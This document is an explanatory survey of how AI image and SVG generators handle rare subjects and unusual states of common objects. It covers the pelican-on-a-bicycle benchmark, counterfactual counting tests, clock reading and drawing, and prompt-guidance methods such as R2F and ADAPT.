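The equation also measures each model relative to the average of the seven. If all seven developers had trained equally on pelicans riding bicycles, the difficulty term would include the resulting gain. The pair's low ranking would then be the only evidence against such training, and the ranking can't separate the effects of training and difficulty.

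Castillo also checked whether the models had memorised a scene. The pelican faces right in all 21 pictures of a pelican on a bicycle, and no other combination is unanimous. But 81% of all the bicycle pictures and 78% of all the pelican pictures also face right, as do 20 of the 21 pelicans on scooters. A bicycle's chain and gears are on its right side, so sellers usually photograph that side, with the front wheel to the right. The models may have learned the pose from ordinary pictures of bicycles. Other combinations also have recurring details, with a sun in every picture of a flamingo in a boat and a basket in 38% of the pictures of cats on bicycles.

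### How far to trust a model as judge

Every score in the experiment came from one model, Luna, rating one picture, and Castillo didn't check whether Luna would give the same score twice. Luna belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models in the test. Castillo argues that this relationship matters little, because a judge that favours one model's style will raise that model's scores across the whole grid, and the equation removes such differences.

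A judge that overlooks certain kinds of fault is harder to correct for. *SVGEval* (2026) tested multimodal language models as judges of SVG drawings and found them fairly good at telling whether a picture had the right subject and looked attractive, but worse at spotting faults of layout and structure. Disconnected frames and misplaced legs are faults of this kind, so if a developer had trained a model to join the frame properly, Luna might not have given it full credit.

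*SVGFaith* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the same weakness in simpler automatic scores. It used pairs of drawings in which one matched the prompt and the other broke it in a single respect, and checked which one each score ranked higher. CLIP and three similar models ranked the correct drawing higher at least 78.9% of the time when the object itself was wrong. When the fault was in the spatial arrangement, or in which object had which property, none of them exceeded 67.2%, where chance is 50%. This also makes the scores in the vision check-up less reliable, because they relied on CLIP and may have rewarded pictures that put the right objects in the wrong places.

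The team then compared ten scoring methods with people's choices between real drawings by six generators. All ten methods, including the team's own, were less accurate when the stronger generator had made the less faithful drawing. The cause is unclear, but the methods may favour a polished style.

*VectorGym* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that people marked SVG drawings more strictly than model judges did, and that the model judges often gave scores near the middle of the scale when they were uncertain. This would make differences between Castillo's drawings look smaller than they were.

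### The whale and the missing counts

Castillo's experiment tests whether models were trained on a famous prompt. It doesn't measure whether rare things are harder to draw, because nobody counted how often pelicans, whales or their combinations with vehicles appear in any of the seven models' training data. Several of the combinations that scored higher are probably just as rare, so the pair's 42nd place isn't good evidence that rare combinations come out badly.

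The whale is the clearest case. Every model drew it better than the pelican, although a whale on a unicycle was never a common picture. By July 2026 a pelican on a bicycle had probably become more common, after nearly two years of Willison's posts and other people's copies. The simplest explanation is the whale's shape. A few smooth curves and a tail make a recognisable whale, whereas a pelican needs a long bill, a pouch, a bent neck, wings and legs, all in the right places. The whale also has no legs to put on the pedals, but this shouldn't affect its rank, because Castillo ranked the animals by how well the animal itself was drawn.

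The comparison separates the difficulty of a shape from the rarity of a combination, but not from the rarity of the animal. Whales are popular in logos and children's books, so models may have seen far more drawings of whales than of pelicans. The other animals don't settle this either. The heron, a bird of roughly similar build, also did better than the pelican, but nobody knows which bird is more common in drawing code. Castillo's expectations of difficulty were unreliable. He chose the otter as an easy animal and the antelope as a hard one, but the antelope finished above the pelican and the otter below it.

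A proper test of the effect of frequency would need a model with open training data, counts of how often each animal, vehicle and pair appears in that data, and a separate measure of how hard each shape is to draw. The corpus search tools described earlier could count mentions in text, but they cannot yet reliably count drawings in code. No one appears to have run such a study on a language model. The closest work, by Udandarao and colleagues, studied image generators, which draw in pixels rather than code.

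Scored SVG benchmarks sort their prompts by type of task, not by how rare the subject is, so they don't measure how well models draw rare subjects. Rodriguez and colleagues took their 300 test drawings from an open collection of SVG files published on GitHub and had human annotators write the descriptions. GPT-5.1 scored 93 out of 100 for drawing from a description, as rated by a model judge. The best score for turning a rough hand sketch into SVG was 72, from Gemini 3 Pro.

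Icons, emojis and logos make up much of that collection, so the high score mostly reflects subjects that people often draw. Language models also learn from public code, so some may have trained on the files in the test. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones draw better.

### Whether developers train for the test

Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that a developer who trained on his prompt would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would test it on other creatures and forms of transport, and a sharp drop in quality would reveal the training. He added that even the best pelicans of the time looked "laughably awful", so any such training wasn't working. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had denied that the company optimises its models for SVG art.

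Castillo's grid is a large-scale version of that check. Willison (2026) wrote that he had spot-checked other animals on other vehicles, but never as diligently.

In April 2026, after GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai drew a very good pelican, Willison informally tested it on a reader's suggestion, a North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter. He reports that the model drew a recognisable opossum on a proper scooter, with a moving tail and a line of Virginia pines behind it. The only fault was that the eyes sometimes fell off the face when it blinked. Like the pelican, the opossum is a common animal in an uncommon situation, but few people could have trained a model to draw it on purpose.

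The argument is evidence only against narrow training. A developer could have a model practise drawing all sorts of animals on all sorts of vehicles, or all sorts of SVG pictures, and every cell of Castillo's grid would improve together. Castillo lists this among the limits of his experiment. He thinks broad training of this kind is the most plausible explanation of what developers are doing, though he can't say which of them do it.

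The evidence is clearest for Google. When the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it advertised better SVG animation. Jeff Dean, who leads Google's work on Gemini, posted a video of a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and an ostrich on roller skates. Willison wrote in October that Google was the only company whose staff he knew had invested specifically in SVG.

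General training of this kind can raise drawing skill without making a model better at much else. Rodriguez and colleagues gave a small open model extra training on SVG tasks, and its rating for drawing from descriptions rose from 55 to 73, above the 67 of a model from the same family with about 30 times as many parameters. Chen and colleagues found that during such training their model kept using the same few basic shapes but combined them better. For example, its drawing of a motorcycle went from four parts in roughly the wrong places to eight in the right places.

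Practice on hundreds of animals and vehicles changes what the pelican drawing tests. In controlled experiments with classifiers and diffusion models, training on more of the possible combinations made the missing ones easier. A good pelican from a model with this practice would be consistent with those experiments, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model can combine things unlike any it has drawn before.

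Pelicans riding bicycles are no longer missing from the web. Willison's weblog alone has 163 posts on the subject, and OpenAI and Google have both shown them in their own videos. Much of this material would be poor training data. Willison expects a model trained on his collection to draw very strange pelicans, since most of the drawings in it are bad. In *scosman/pelicans_riding_bicycles*, a post from April 2026, he approved of a collection by Steve Cosman that aims to make the training data worse, for example by labelling a bear on a snowboard "Pelican Riding a Bicycle #1".

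### Pelicans up to November 2026

The faults that remain are mostly in how the bird and the bicycle fit together. In February 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Elon Musk's review of a pelican drawn by Claude Opus. The pedals weren't connected to the rear wheel, the handlebars weren't attached, and both of the pelican's legs were on the same side of the bicycle.

The misplaced legs can result from the order in which shapes are drawn. Later shapes cover earlier ones, so a rider seen from the side needs one leg in the code before the bicycle's frame and the other after it. A model that finishes the bicycle and then adds a whole pelican will put both legs in front. To avoid this, it has to draw part of the pelican before the frame and part after it, and no picture of a pelican or a bicycle alone would teach it to do that.

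In his first year of testing, Willison found that models that drew better pelicans also tended to be better at other things. In July 2026, he wrote that this link was "mostly severed" (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*). GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which he considered stronger models overall. He still doubted that developers were training on his prompt, but thought Google might have optimised for drawing any animal on a vehicle. He now finds the test most useful for comparing models from the same family, or one model at different effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering.

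The pelican drawings have nevertheless improved a lot. This table lists some of Willison's results since September, most at the highest effort setting that produced a picture.

| Model | Month | What worked | What didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | legs on either side of the frame, feet on the pedals, wing on the handlebars | nothing he mentioned |
| Mistral Large 4 | October | good pouch, well-proportioned frame | both pedals in front of the frame |
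| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | good frame and beak, feet on the pedals | both legs on one side |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | good frame, legs on the correct sides | pouch slightly out of line with the beak |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | good bird and bicycle, feet on the correct sides | nothing he mentioned |
| GLM-5.4 | November | recognisable pelican | a frame that looked as if it wouldn't steer |

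In September, Willison (2026) judged every pelican by GPT-6 Astra better than the best one by GPT-5.6 Sol (*The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*). Below its highest effort setting, though, Astra still didn't reliably put the pelican's legs on both sides of the bicycle frame. These are one person's opinions of single drawings, and another attempt by the same model might look different.

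The reasoning effort setting makes a large difference to the quality of the drawing. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, reported that at the lowest setting the model drew a plain pelican using about 2,000 tokens, which cost 10 cents. At the highest setting it used nearly 66,000 tokens, took 14 minutes and cost $3.30. The result was the best pelican he had seen from any Anthropic model. While reasoning, the model worked out that the beak would overlap the bird's helmet, so it made the helmet smaller. Willison found a similar gain with Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Its pelican at the highest setting cost about six times as much as at the next setting down, and looked as good as those of a more expensive model.

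A model's training is the same at every reasoning setting, so training data alone can't explain how well it draws. Reasoning seems best suited to rare combinations of common things, because a model can calculate where a foot should meet a pedal without having seen a pelican ride a bicycle.

Showing a model its own drawing helped less than one might expect. In November 2025, Robert Glaser let models that accept images, now a year old, render their pelicans, look at them and try again. Willison reports in *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle* that the models added details such as spokes and a water bottle but mostly kept their original arrangement of bird and bicycle.

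### Stranger prompts and a rare parrot

Tom Gally wanted prompts further from the familiar pelican, so he wrote 30 with Claude's help. They follow the same pattern but vary the action as well as the subject, such as an octopus operating a pipe organ, a giraffe assembling a grandfather clock and a venus flytrap swallowing a street lamp. In many of them, a creature without hands does something that needs hands, so the model has to work out how the body could fit the object.

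Results from 2025 were uneven. Willison describes DeepSeek V3.2-Exp's steam engine as a floating brown pill, next to a butterfly that may have been on fire. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew a good excavator with a blobby sloth in it, while Grok Code Fast 1 drew a green alien standing on grey blocks.

Gally has since begun a second round. *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026), a website that Claude Fable 5.1 built for him, shows drawings by six newer models for the first ten prompts, beside those by the ten models from 2025. The site's code includes tags for opting out of AI training, which may help keep the prompts unfamiliar. The drawings are not scored, so visitors have to compare them by eye, and nobody has measured how rare the prompts are. The prompts are public, and a developer training a model to draw animals and vehicles would be less likely to cover them.

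Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender tried to avoid familiar drawing code altogether. They gave 14 multimodal language models a canvas with a starting shape and asked for the most original drawing that used the shape. The models drew by calling tools such as "draw circles" and saw the canvas after every turn. Human raters then scored 2,100 of these drawings, along with 300 that people had made in an earlier study, without being told which were which.

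On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' drawings averaged 0.56 for creativity, compared with 0.41 for the human drawings. The models' drawings were less recognisable, averaging 0.45 compared with 0.53, and only four of the 14 models beat the human average for recognisability. GPT-6 Astra made the most creative drawings. The researchers argue that the unfamiliar tools prevent a model from relying on drawing code it has already seen, but this is only partly true, because drawing a circle from its centre and radius works much the same way in SVG. The models could also choose their own subjects and tended to return to a few ideas, so the ratings don't measure how well they would draw a rare subject on request.

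In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, Willison (2026) describes using Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026 to make an SVG poster with a rare subject. The poster was about the project to save the kakapo, a flightless, nocturnal parrot from New Zealand, of which only 325 are alive. He wanted the bird to look more realistic, especially its face, so he told the model to search the web for reference pictures.

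The finished poster shows a plump green parrot with a whiskered face, sitting on a branch with the red fruit that kakapos need to breed. Willison had to send the model pictures of places where the text didn't fit, because Google's tool couldn't show the model its own drawing.

The kakapo's face posed a different problem from the pelican's legs. Reasoning about coordinates can place a wing on a handlebar, but it can't supply the look of a face that the model doesn't know well. The reference pictures may have provided what the training data lacked. However, Willison asked for a more realistic face in the same message, and a second attempt without pictures might also have improved it. The kakapo may not be especially rare in the training data either, since it is famous despite its small population and has many more photographs online than living individuals.

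## Common objects in uncommon states

A language model may draw a kakapo's face badly because its training data included too few kakapos. A lack of examples can't explain why a model miscounts a dog's legs or draws a clock showing the wrong time, because the training data contain many dogs and clocks. But almost all of those dogs have four legs, and a great many of the clocks show ten past ten. The proposed explanation is that models learn to expect the ordinary state so strongly that the expectation outweighs what a picture shows or what the user asks for.

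### Counting a fifth leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things and asked multimodal language models to count their parts. They used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 animals, giving birds three legs and mammals five. They also changed brand logos, for example by giving Adidas a fourth stripe, and used programs to add or remove one element in flags, chess positions and game boards. They checked the pictures by hand and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

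Five models from early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. The table shows their average results on the altered versions and the accuracy of GPT-5, which the researchers added later. The "usual answer" is the correct answer for the unaltered picture.

| Altered subject | Five models: correct | Five models: usual answer | GPT-5: correct |
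|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2% | 94% | 5% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6% | 93% | 15% |
| National flags | 9% | 89% | 26% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% | 85% |
| Game boards | 2% | 93% | 18% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 17% averages these tasks with two others. One consisted of yes/no questions about optical illusions, half of them unaltered, and the models scored 51%, about the same as guessing. Without the illusions, the average is 11%. The other task used grids in which every cell but one followed a pattern the researchers had invented. The models counted the shapes in the odd cell correctly 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. The models' expectations can therefore also come from the rest of the picture.

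The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models knew the subjects, but it doesn't establish that they could count. A model that recognises a puma can answer "four" from memory when asked how many legs it has.

### Expectation against evidence

The explanation resembles Bayes' rule for combining an earlier belief with new evidence:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

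Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's training favours four legs over five on a dog by 10,000 to 1, and that a picture of a five-legged dog favours five over four by 500 to 1. The combined odds still favour four by 20 to 1. With ten times as many four-legged dogs in the training data, and no more five-legged ones, they would favour four by 200 to 1. Models don't explicitly do this calculation, but it shows how the problem differs from a lack of knowledge about an object. Although more pictures of shoebills should make shoebills easier to recognise, more pictures of ordinary dogs should make five-legged dogs harder to recognise.

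No study in this area has tested that prediction by counting ordinary examples in the training data. The indirect evidence from model size is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that the larger of two Pixtral models gave the usual answer more often than the smaller one (72% against 59%), as did the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models (68% against 53%). They suggest this is because larger models have memorised more ordinary facts. But in *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were more accurate on altered pictures in every open family they tested except Gemma 3.

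### Weak counting, poor eyesight or bad pictures

Models count badly even when there is no usual number to mislead them, so some of the errors could be ordinary miscounts. In Vo and colleagues' animal pictures, each animal had exactly one extra leg, so a model that missed one leg would give the usual answer. Alzahrani and colleagues used a better design, with 554 pairs of pictures that each had an ordinary version and one with an altered number of parts. Some of the changes were larger, such as a giraffe with five heads. They kept most of the counts small, since models count small numbers best.

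Sixteen models, choosing among four answers, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. When they got an altered picture wrong, they chose the usual count 77% of the time, compared with about a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The majority answer of 25 people, who saw each picture for a few seconds, was correct for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. A single person would probably score lower, but these results show that the pictures weren't ambiguous.

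Weak counting still accounts for some of the failures. Accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the right answer was two, but 20% when it was seven or more. An experiment by Vo and colleagues also points to weak counting. They showed o4-mini one normal and one five-legged animal, both labelled, and warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of usual answers fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%, so most of the new answers were also wrong. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, though it may partly have copied the "five" from the example.

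Low resolution explains little of the error. When Vo and colleagues tripled the width and height of the pictures, average accuracy rose from 15% to 18%. To test whether information about the extra leg was lost before it reached the language model, they trained a simple classifier on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The full model scored 50%, which is chance, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

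This suggests that the information is present but the language model doesn't use it. However, the classifier was trained on about 5,600 generated pictures, so it may have detected traces of the editing instead of counting legs. The full model also scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, a task where prior knowledge favours neither number.

Alzahrani and colleagues examined the internals of some models and found that attention to the parts in question was weaker when the models gave the usual answer. Strengthening that attention reduced the errors. The models gave the usual count for about two thirds of pictures with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. One possible reason is that a leg that doesn't show in a photograph is usually just hidden, so a missing leg is weaker evidence of an unusual count than an extra one.

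### Hints and tools

Simple hints improve accuracy only slightly. Vo and colleagues raised it by two points by telling models to answer only from what was visible, and by three points by asking them to double-check. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some pictures had been altered, average accuracy rose by four points, to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering also added about four points.

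Removing the background had a larger effect. When Vo and colleagues masked it out, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. This supports the idea that recognising the scene triggers the usual answer, but masking may also have made the parts easier to count. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the relevant parts, which they kept the same size, and accuracy rose by only four points.

Tools helped when models used them. In ChatGPT, o4-mini could crop and enlarge pictures with code, but it did so for only 30% of the questions. Its overall accuracy was 25%, compared with 23% without tools. It scored 52% on the questions where it used the tools, though it may have used them on easier questions. Molmo, an open model that can mark each object's position before counting, did better. Its largest version got 49% of the animal questions right overall, and 90% when it marked the legs first.

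The weakness persisted in 2026, but the evidence doesn't cover the strongest models. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on the ordinary pictures in *CounterCount* and 47.5% on the altered ones. It was not Anthropic's most capable model. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which extends altered-picture tests to clothing, industrial objects and medical images, also found that models' errors systematically followed their prior expectations.

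### Reading clocks

*AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) describes ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks that Alek Safar launched in September 2025. Safar gave 180 clock faces to eleven models and five people. The people read 89.1% correctly, and the best model read 13.3% correctly. The median error was three minutes for the people and an hour for that model.

Models have quickly become better at reading clocks since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 50.1% for the top model, and by September 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol Max had reached 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for people. OpenAI has since released stronger models. Illingworth thinks the gap narrowed because someone made clock reading a benchmark and anyone can generate as many labelled clocks as they like. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

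Models did not always score higher with more reasoning. An earlier leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page shows 32.8% for GPT-5 Chat and 11.1% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its "thinking" version.

It is less clear that expectation causes these errors. ClockBench scores all wrong readings the same, so its results don't show whether mistakes lean towards ten past ten. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, suggest instead that training sets probably lack clocks showing a range of times. If so, the models never learned to read the hands properly, which would explain the errors without a strong default to one time.

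The results of targeted training fit this account. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro read the time to within a minute on 22% of plain clock pictures. Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller open model, did so on 17% before special training on dials and 67% afterwards.

### Drawing clocks

In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) prompted 52 image generators to draw three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. He then requested 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, and counted a picture as correct only if all three clocks were right.

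| How the prompt gave the times | 20 current models | 12 models on a second platform |
|---|---|---|
| in digits | 34% | 54% |
| as a description of where the hands point | 30% | 50% |
| as that description plus a drawn dial to copy | 75% | 81% |

The 34% score requires all three clocks to be right, so it understates how often the models get a single clock right. If the clocks succeeded or failed independently, each would be right about 70% of the time. Current generators therefore often follow the request, but not reliably. They can put the hands in unusual positions when given a drawn dial to copy, so much of the difficulty must lie in turning words into hand positions.

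In older image generators, the time given in the prompt had almost no effect on the clock hands. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Flux.1, on prompts for clocks at 48 different times. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within six degrees of the right position. A clock set at random would pass about 0.4% of the time, because only three of the 720 possible minutes are close enough. The hands were off by about 90 degrees on average, as expected by chance.

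The same team found that 10:10 was the most common time several models drew, even though the requested times varied. It made up 34% of the readable clocks from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 48% from Flux.2 and 47% from Google's Nano Banana.

The researchers then tried to correct Stable Diffusion 2.1 by training it further on about 10,000 clocks that covered nearly every minute of the dial, without overrepresenting 10:10. Accuracy stayed below 1% when the prompt gave the time in writing. It rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks, when they replaced the written time with the angles of the two hands, encoded as numbers. A shortage of unusual clocks therefore can't be the whole problem for this model. It also couldn't turn "7:15" into angles, and drew a familiar clock instead. The result may not hold for newer generators, which understand prompts much better.

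Similarly, when asked for a given fraction of a pizza or pie, the four open generators tended to draw a whole one or a conventional slice. Their portions were within ten percentage points of the requested amount about 20% of the time, roughly the rate expected from random portions.

### The full wine glass

ChatGPT users used to complain that it would not draw a wine glass filled to the brim. In *Why Can't ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user blamed the training pictures, because restaurants almost never fill a wine glass to the top. The user called this a "template or overtraining effect" and recommended asking for a mug instead, since people do fill mugs to the top.

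The complaints concerned DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier image generator. In March 2025, OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with a generator built into its language model GPT-4o. Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new image generation tool is impressive* reported that a user had generated a full glass with the new tool. A later poster in *Why Can’t ChatGPT* proposed closing the thread, saying the new model had solved the problem.

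Nobody outside OpenAI knows what made the difference. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) attributes the new generator's abilities to its being "natively multimodal", and a model that handles text and images together may well follow unusual prompts more closely. OpenAI could also have added pictures of full glasses to the training data, but ChatGPT improved on other unusual prompts too. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) repeated a set of prompts for objects and bodies with odd parts. In November 2024, ChatGPT had failed 11 of them in three tries each, and by July 2025 it was very substantially better.

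Language models that draw in code still struggle with common objects in uncommon states. *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜*, published by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 in September 2026, describes a game in which nine models drew 150 words or phrases as SVG and other models guessed what each picture showed. The players included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Ordinary words scored between 70 and 87 points, while phrases that contradict common sense scored 34 at most. No model recognised any drawing of a cat cleaning up a person's mess, and most guessed wrong when the phrase was "mouse chasing cat".

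The guessers were also language models with the same biases, so a low score doesn't show whether the drawing or the guess was wrong. They might have answered "cat chasing mouse" even for a correct drawing of a mouse chasing a cat.

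## Attempts to improve results on rare concepts

A model that draws a rare combination badly may never have learned the parts, or an ordinary prompt may fail to bring out what it learned. Attempts to improve the picture help researchers tell which explanation is right. If they get a good picture by changing only the prompt or how they run the trained model, the model must already have had the ability, but if they have to train it further, it may not have. Small diffusion models sometimes learned a new combination before ordinary prompts could produce it, and several teams have looked for the same hidden ability in large image generators.

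### Starting from a common relative

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Rare-to-Frequent* that a diffusion model often draws a rare combination of concepts better if it is guided by a more common related concept for some of its early steps. In their method, R2F, a language model chooses the common concept, and the image generator needs no further training. The method relies on rough shapes forming early and fine detail later.

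Take the prompt "a horned bearded spotted raccoon smiling". The paper doesn't give a rewriting of this prompt, but its rules would lead to something like this:

1. GPT-4o splits the prompt by object. Here there is only one, the raccoon.
2. It decides whether the object is rare as described. A raccoon with horns and a beard is.
3. It separates the main noun from the attributes and replaces the noun with a more common one that suits them. "Raccoon" might become "animal", giving "a horned bearded spotted animal smiling".
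4. It rates how much fine detail the picture needs, from 1 to 5. In the paper's examples, horns get 3 and hair gets 5, so the raccoon might get 4.
5. The generator takes 50 steps to turn noise into a picture. With a rating of 4, it alternates between the two prompts for the first 30 steps, one step with "animal" and the next with "raccoon". For the last 20 steps it uses only the true prompt.

A rating of 1 gives 5 alternating steps and a rating of 5 gives 40. If a prompt has several rare objects, each gets its own replacement and its own handover step. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to a pelican on a bicycle, "a cheetah driving a car" became "an animal driving a car" with a rating of 2, so the generator alternates between the two prompts for only ten steps.

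When the generator kept the common prompt until the end, the pictures mostly showed the common thing. Finishing a picture of the common thing and then editing it gave worse results than using the true prompt throughout. With that method, a "zebra-striped duck" kept most of the zebra.

### Results on RareBench

To test R2F, Park and colleagues built RareBench, which has 320 prompts in eight categories. GPT-4o proposed pairings of attributes and objects that rarely or never occur, and people picked the rarest and most interesting. GPT-4o also rated how well each picture matched its prompt, and ten people did the same without knowing which method had made each picture. On the 0 to 100 scale, 75 means that the picture shows most of the prompt with minor discrepancies, and 50 means that it misses key parts.

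The table compares Stable Diffusion 3.0 alone with the same generator using R2F.

| Category | Example | GPT-4o: alone | GPT-4o: R2F | People: alone | People: R2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | a hairy frog | 49.4 | 89.4 | 66.9 | 86.3 |
| Shape | a banana-shaped apple | 76.3 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| Texture | a tiger-striped lizard | 53.1 | 81.9 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
| Action | a yawning crab | 71.9 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 79.4 |
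| Mixed attributes | a rainbow elephant spitting fire | 65.0 | 72.5 | 70.8 | 75.6 |
| Two objects side by side | a hairy shark and two wigged octopuses | 55.0 | 70.0 | 64.6 | 71.3 |
| Two objects in a relation | a thorny snake coiling around a star-shaped drum | 51.2 | 58.8 | 55.2 | 57.9 |
| Complex scenes | several rare objects together | 70.0 | 73.8 | 63.5 | 67.3 |
| **Average** | | 61.5 | 75.7 | 67.0 | 73.7 |

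R2F improved results in every category, by an average of 14 points in GPT-4o's ratings and 7 in human ratings. GPT-4o also proposed the prompts and wrote the replacements, so the human ratings are safer to rely on.

The language model supplied only words, and Stable Diffusion 3.0 drew every picture without further training, so it must already have been able to draw a hairy frog, even though direct requests often failed. Rewording alone was enough for some prompts. When GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts to make them easier to draw, the score for actions rose from 71.9 to 85.6, above R2F's 80.0, but the score for shapes fell from 76.3 to 65.6. A few requests, such as a diamond-shaped durian, failed even after careful rewording but succeeded with R2F.

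### How rare the prompts are

The researchers asked GPT-4 whether each RareBench prompt contained something rare, and it answered yes for 98.1% of them, compared with 17.4% for T2I-CompBench, an older test. Nobody counted how often RareBench's combinations occur in any training data, and a language model can be wrong about what is rare. The instructions for a later method include the claim that horned frogs do not exist, but they are South American amphibians that many people keep as pets.

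In one experiment that did use counts, researchers asked Stable Diffusion 3.0 for flower-patterned versions of various animals and found that accuracy fell as the animal's name became rarer in the captions of LAION-400M. Accuracy rose considerably when the early generation steps used the prompt "a flower-patterned bear", which the model easily draws as a soft toy. The fall in accuracy agrees with the trend for single concepts, and the improvement shows that some of the failures on rarer animals can be reversed without adding pictures of them to the training data.

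Counts were less useful for choosing the common relative. R2F scored 89.4 in the property category when GPT-4o chose the relative without counts, and 85.9 when it chose from the 20 words that most often follow the attribute in LAION-400M's captions. Using the most frequent following noun scored 81.3, and the generator alone scored 49.4. The counts did worse because a word that often follows an attribute can be part of a name. After "bearded", the most frequent words are "man", "dragon", "collie" and "iris", and the last three give the names of a lizard, a breed of dog and a garden flower. The researchers also point out that Stable Diffusion 3.0 was trained on other, undisclosed captions, so the counts may not match its training data.

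### What the theory assumes

The paper explains R2F with a simplified model in which a picture is a point with two coordinates, one for the attribute and one for the object. Real pictures of furry frogs form a cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The generator's distribution for furry frogs has the right centre, but its standard deviation along the attribute coordinate is 20 because the generator was trained on so few examples. Its distribution for furry dogs matches real pictures of furry dogs exactly, but is centred 10 units away from the furry frogs along the object coordinate.

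Suppose that at each step the program mixes the changes the generator would make for the two prompts, with weights of 0.8 for the frog and 0.2 for the dog. The centre of the resulting cloud moves 2 units towards the dog, which makes the frog slightly dog-like, but the spread along the attribute coordinate drops from 20 to about 2.2, so the frog is reliably furry. The distance between the generator's cloud and the real one, measured by how far the points must move to turn one cloud into the other, falls from 19 to about 2.3.

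The paper proves that some mixture beats the rare prompt alone whenever

σ ≥ 1 + √(d² + 0.2)

where σ is the spread of the rare concept along the attribute coordinate and d is the distance between the two centres. With d = 10, σ has to be at least about 11. A close relative therefore helps in more cases than a distant one.

The proof assumes that the generator's distribution for the rare concept is centred correctly but too broad. This is plausible for a furry frog, since the generator has learned both frogs and fur. For a shoebill, which barely appears in its training data, the centre would probably be wrong too, and mixing in a heron would give a picture closer to a heron.

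### Changing the signals inside the generator

Other methods change the generator's internal numbers. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, increased the spread of the numbers that represent the prompt's words before the network combined them with the picture. Rare meanings then appeared clearly in generated images, videos and edited pictures. The method gives the generator no information about what a rare thing looks like, so its success is direct evidence of hidden ability. It resembles exaggerating blue to get small generators to produce small blue circles.

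R2F can produce different pictures from the same prompt because GPT-4o doesn't always give the same detail ratings. *ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, March 2026) replaces the ratings with a measurement of attention, which is how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. It tracks the highest value that each word reaches anywhere in the picture, since these values fall as the words' parts of the picture settle. With one rare object, it switches to the true prompt once the values for all the words are below 0.025.

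ADAPT also changes the summary of the prompt that the generator receives, another list of numbers. If f is the summary of the common prompt and r is the summary of the rare one, the program computes

Δ = r − (f·r ÷ f·f) × f

which removes from r everything that points in the same direction as f. With invented numbers, if "a horned animal" is (2, 0) and "a horned raccoon" is (3, 1), then Δ is (0, 1), the part that belongs only to the raccoon. The program adds a weighted amount of Δ to the common summary, so the generator gets one steady summary instead of one that switches at every step. A third change adds guidance from the attribute alone, such as "made of steel".

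ADAPT raised the RareBench average to 83.1, against 75.7 for R2F on the same generator. The largest gain, from 58.8 to 75.0, was on prompts with two objects in a relation. But the result still depends on which language model writes the common prompts. On single objects, ADAPT scored 86.0 and R2F 80.6 when GPT-4o wrote them, but 76.8 and 76.4 when LLaMA3, a small open model, did. ADAPT also has trouble when the common and true prompts differ greatly in length or meaning.

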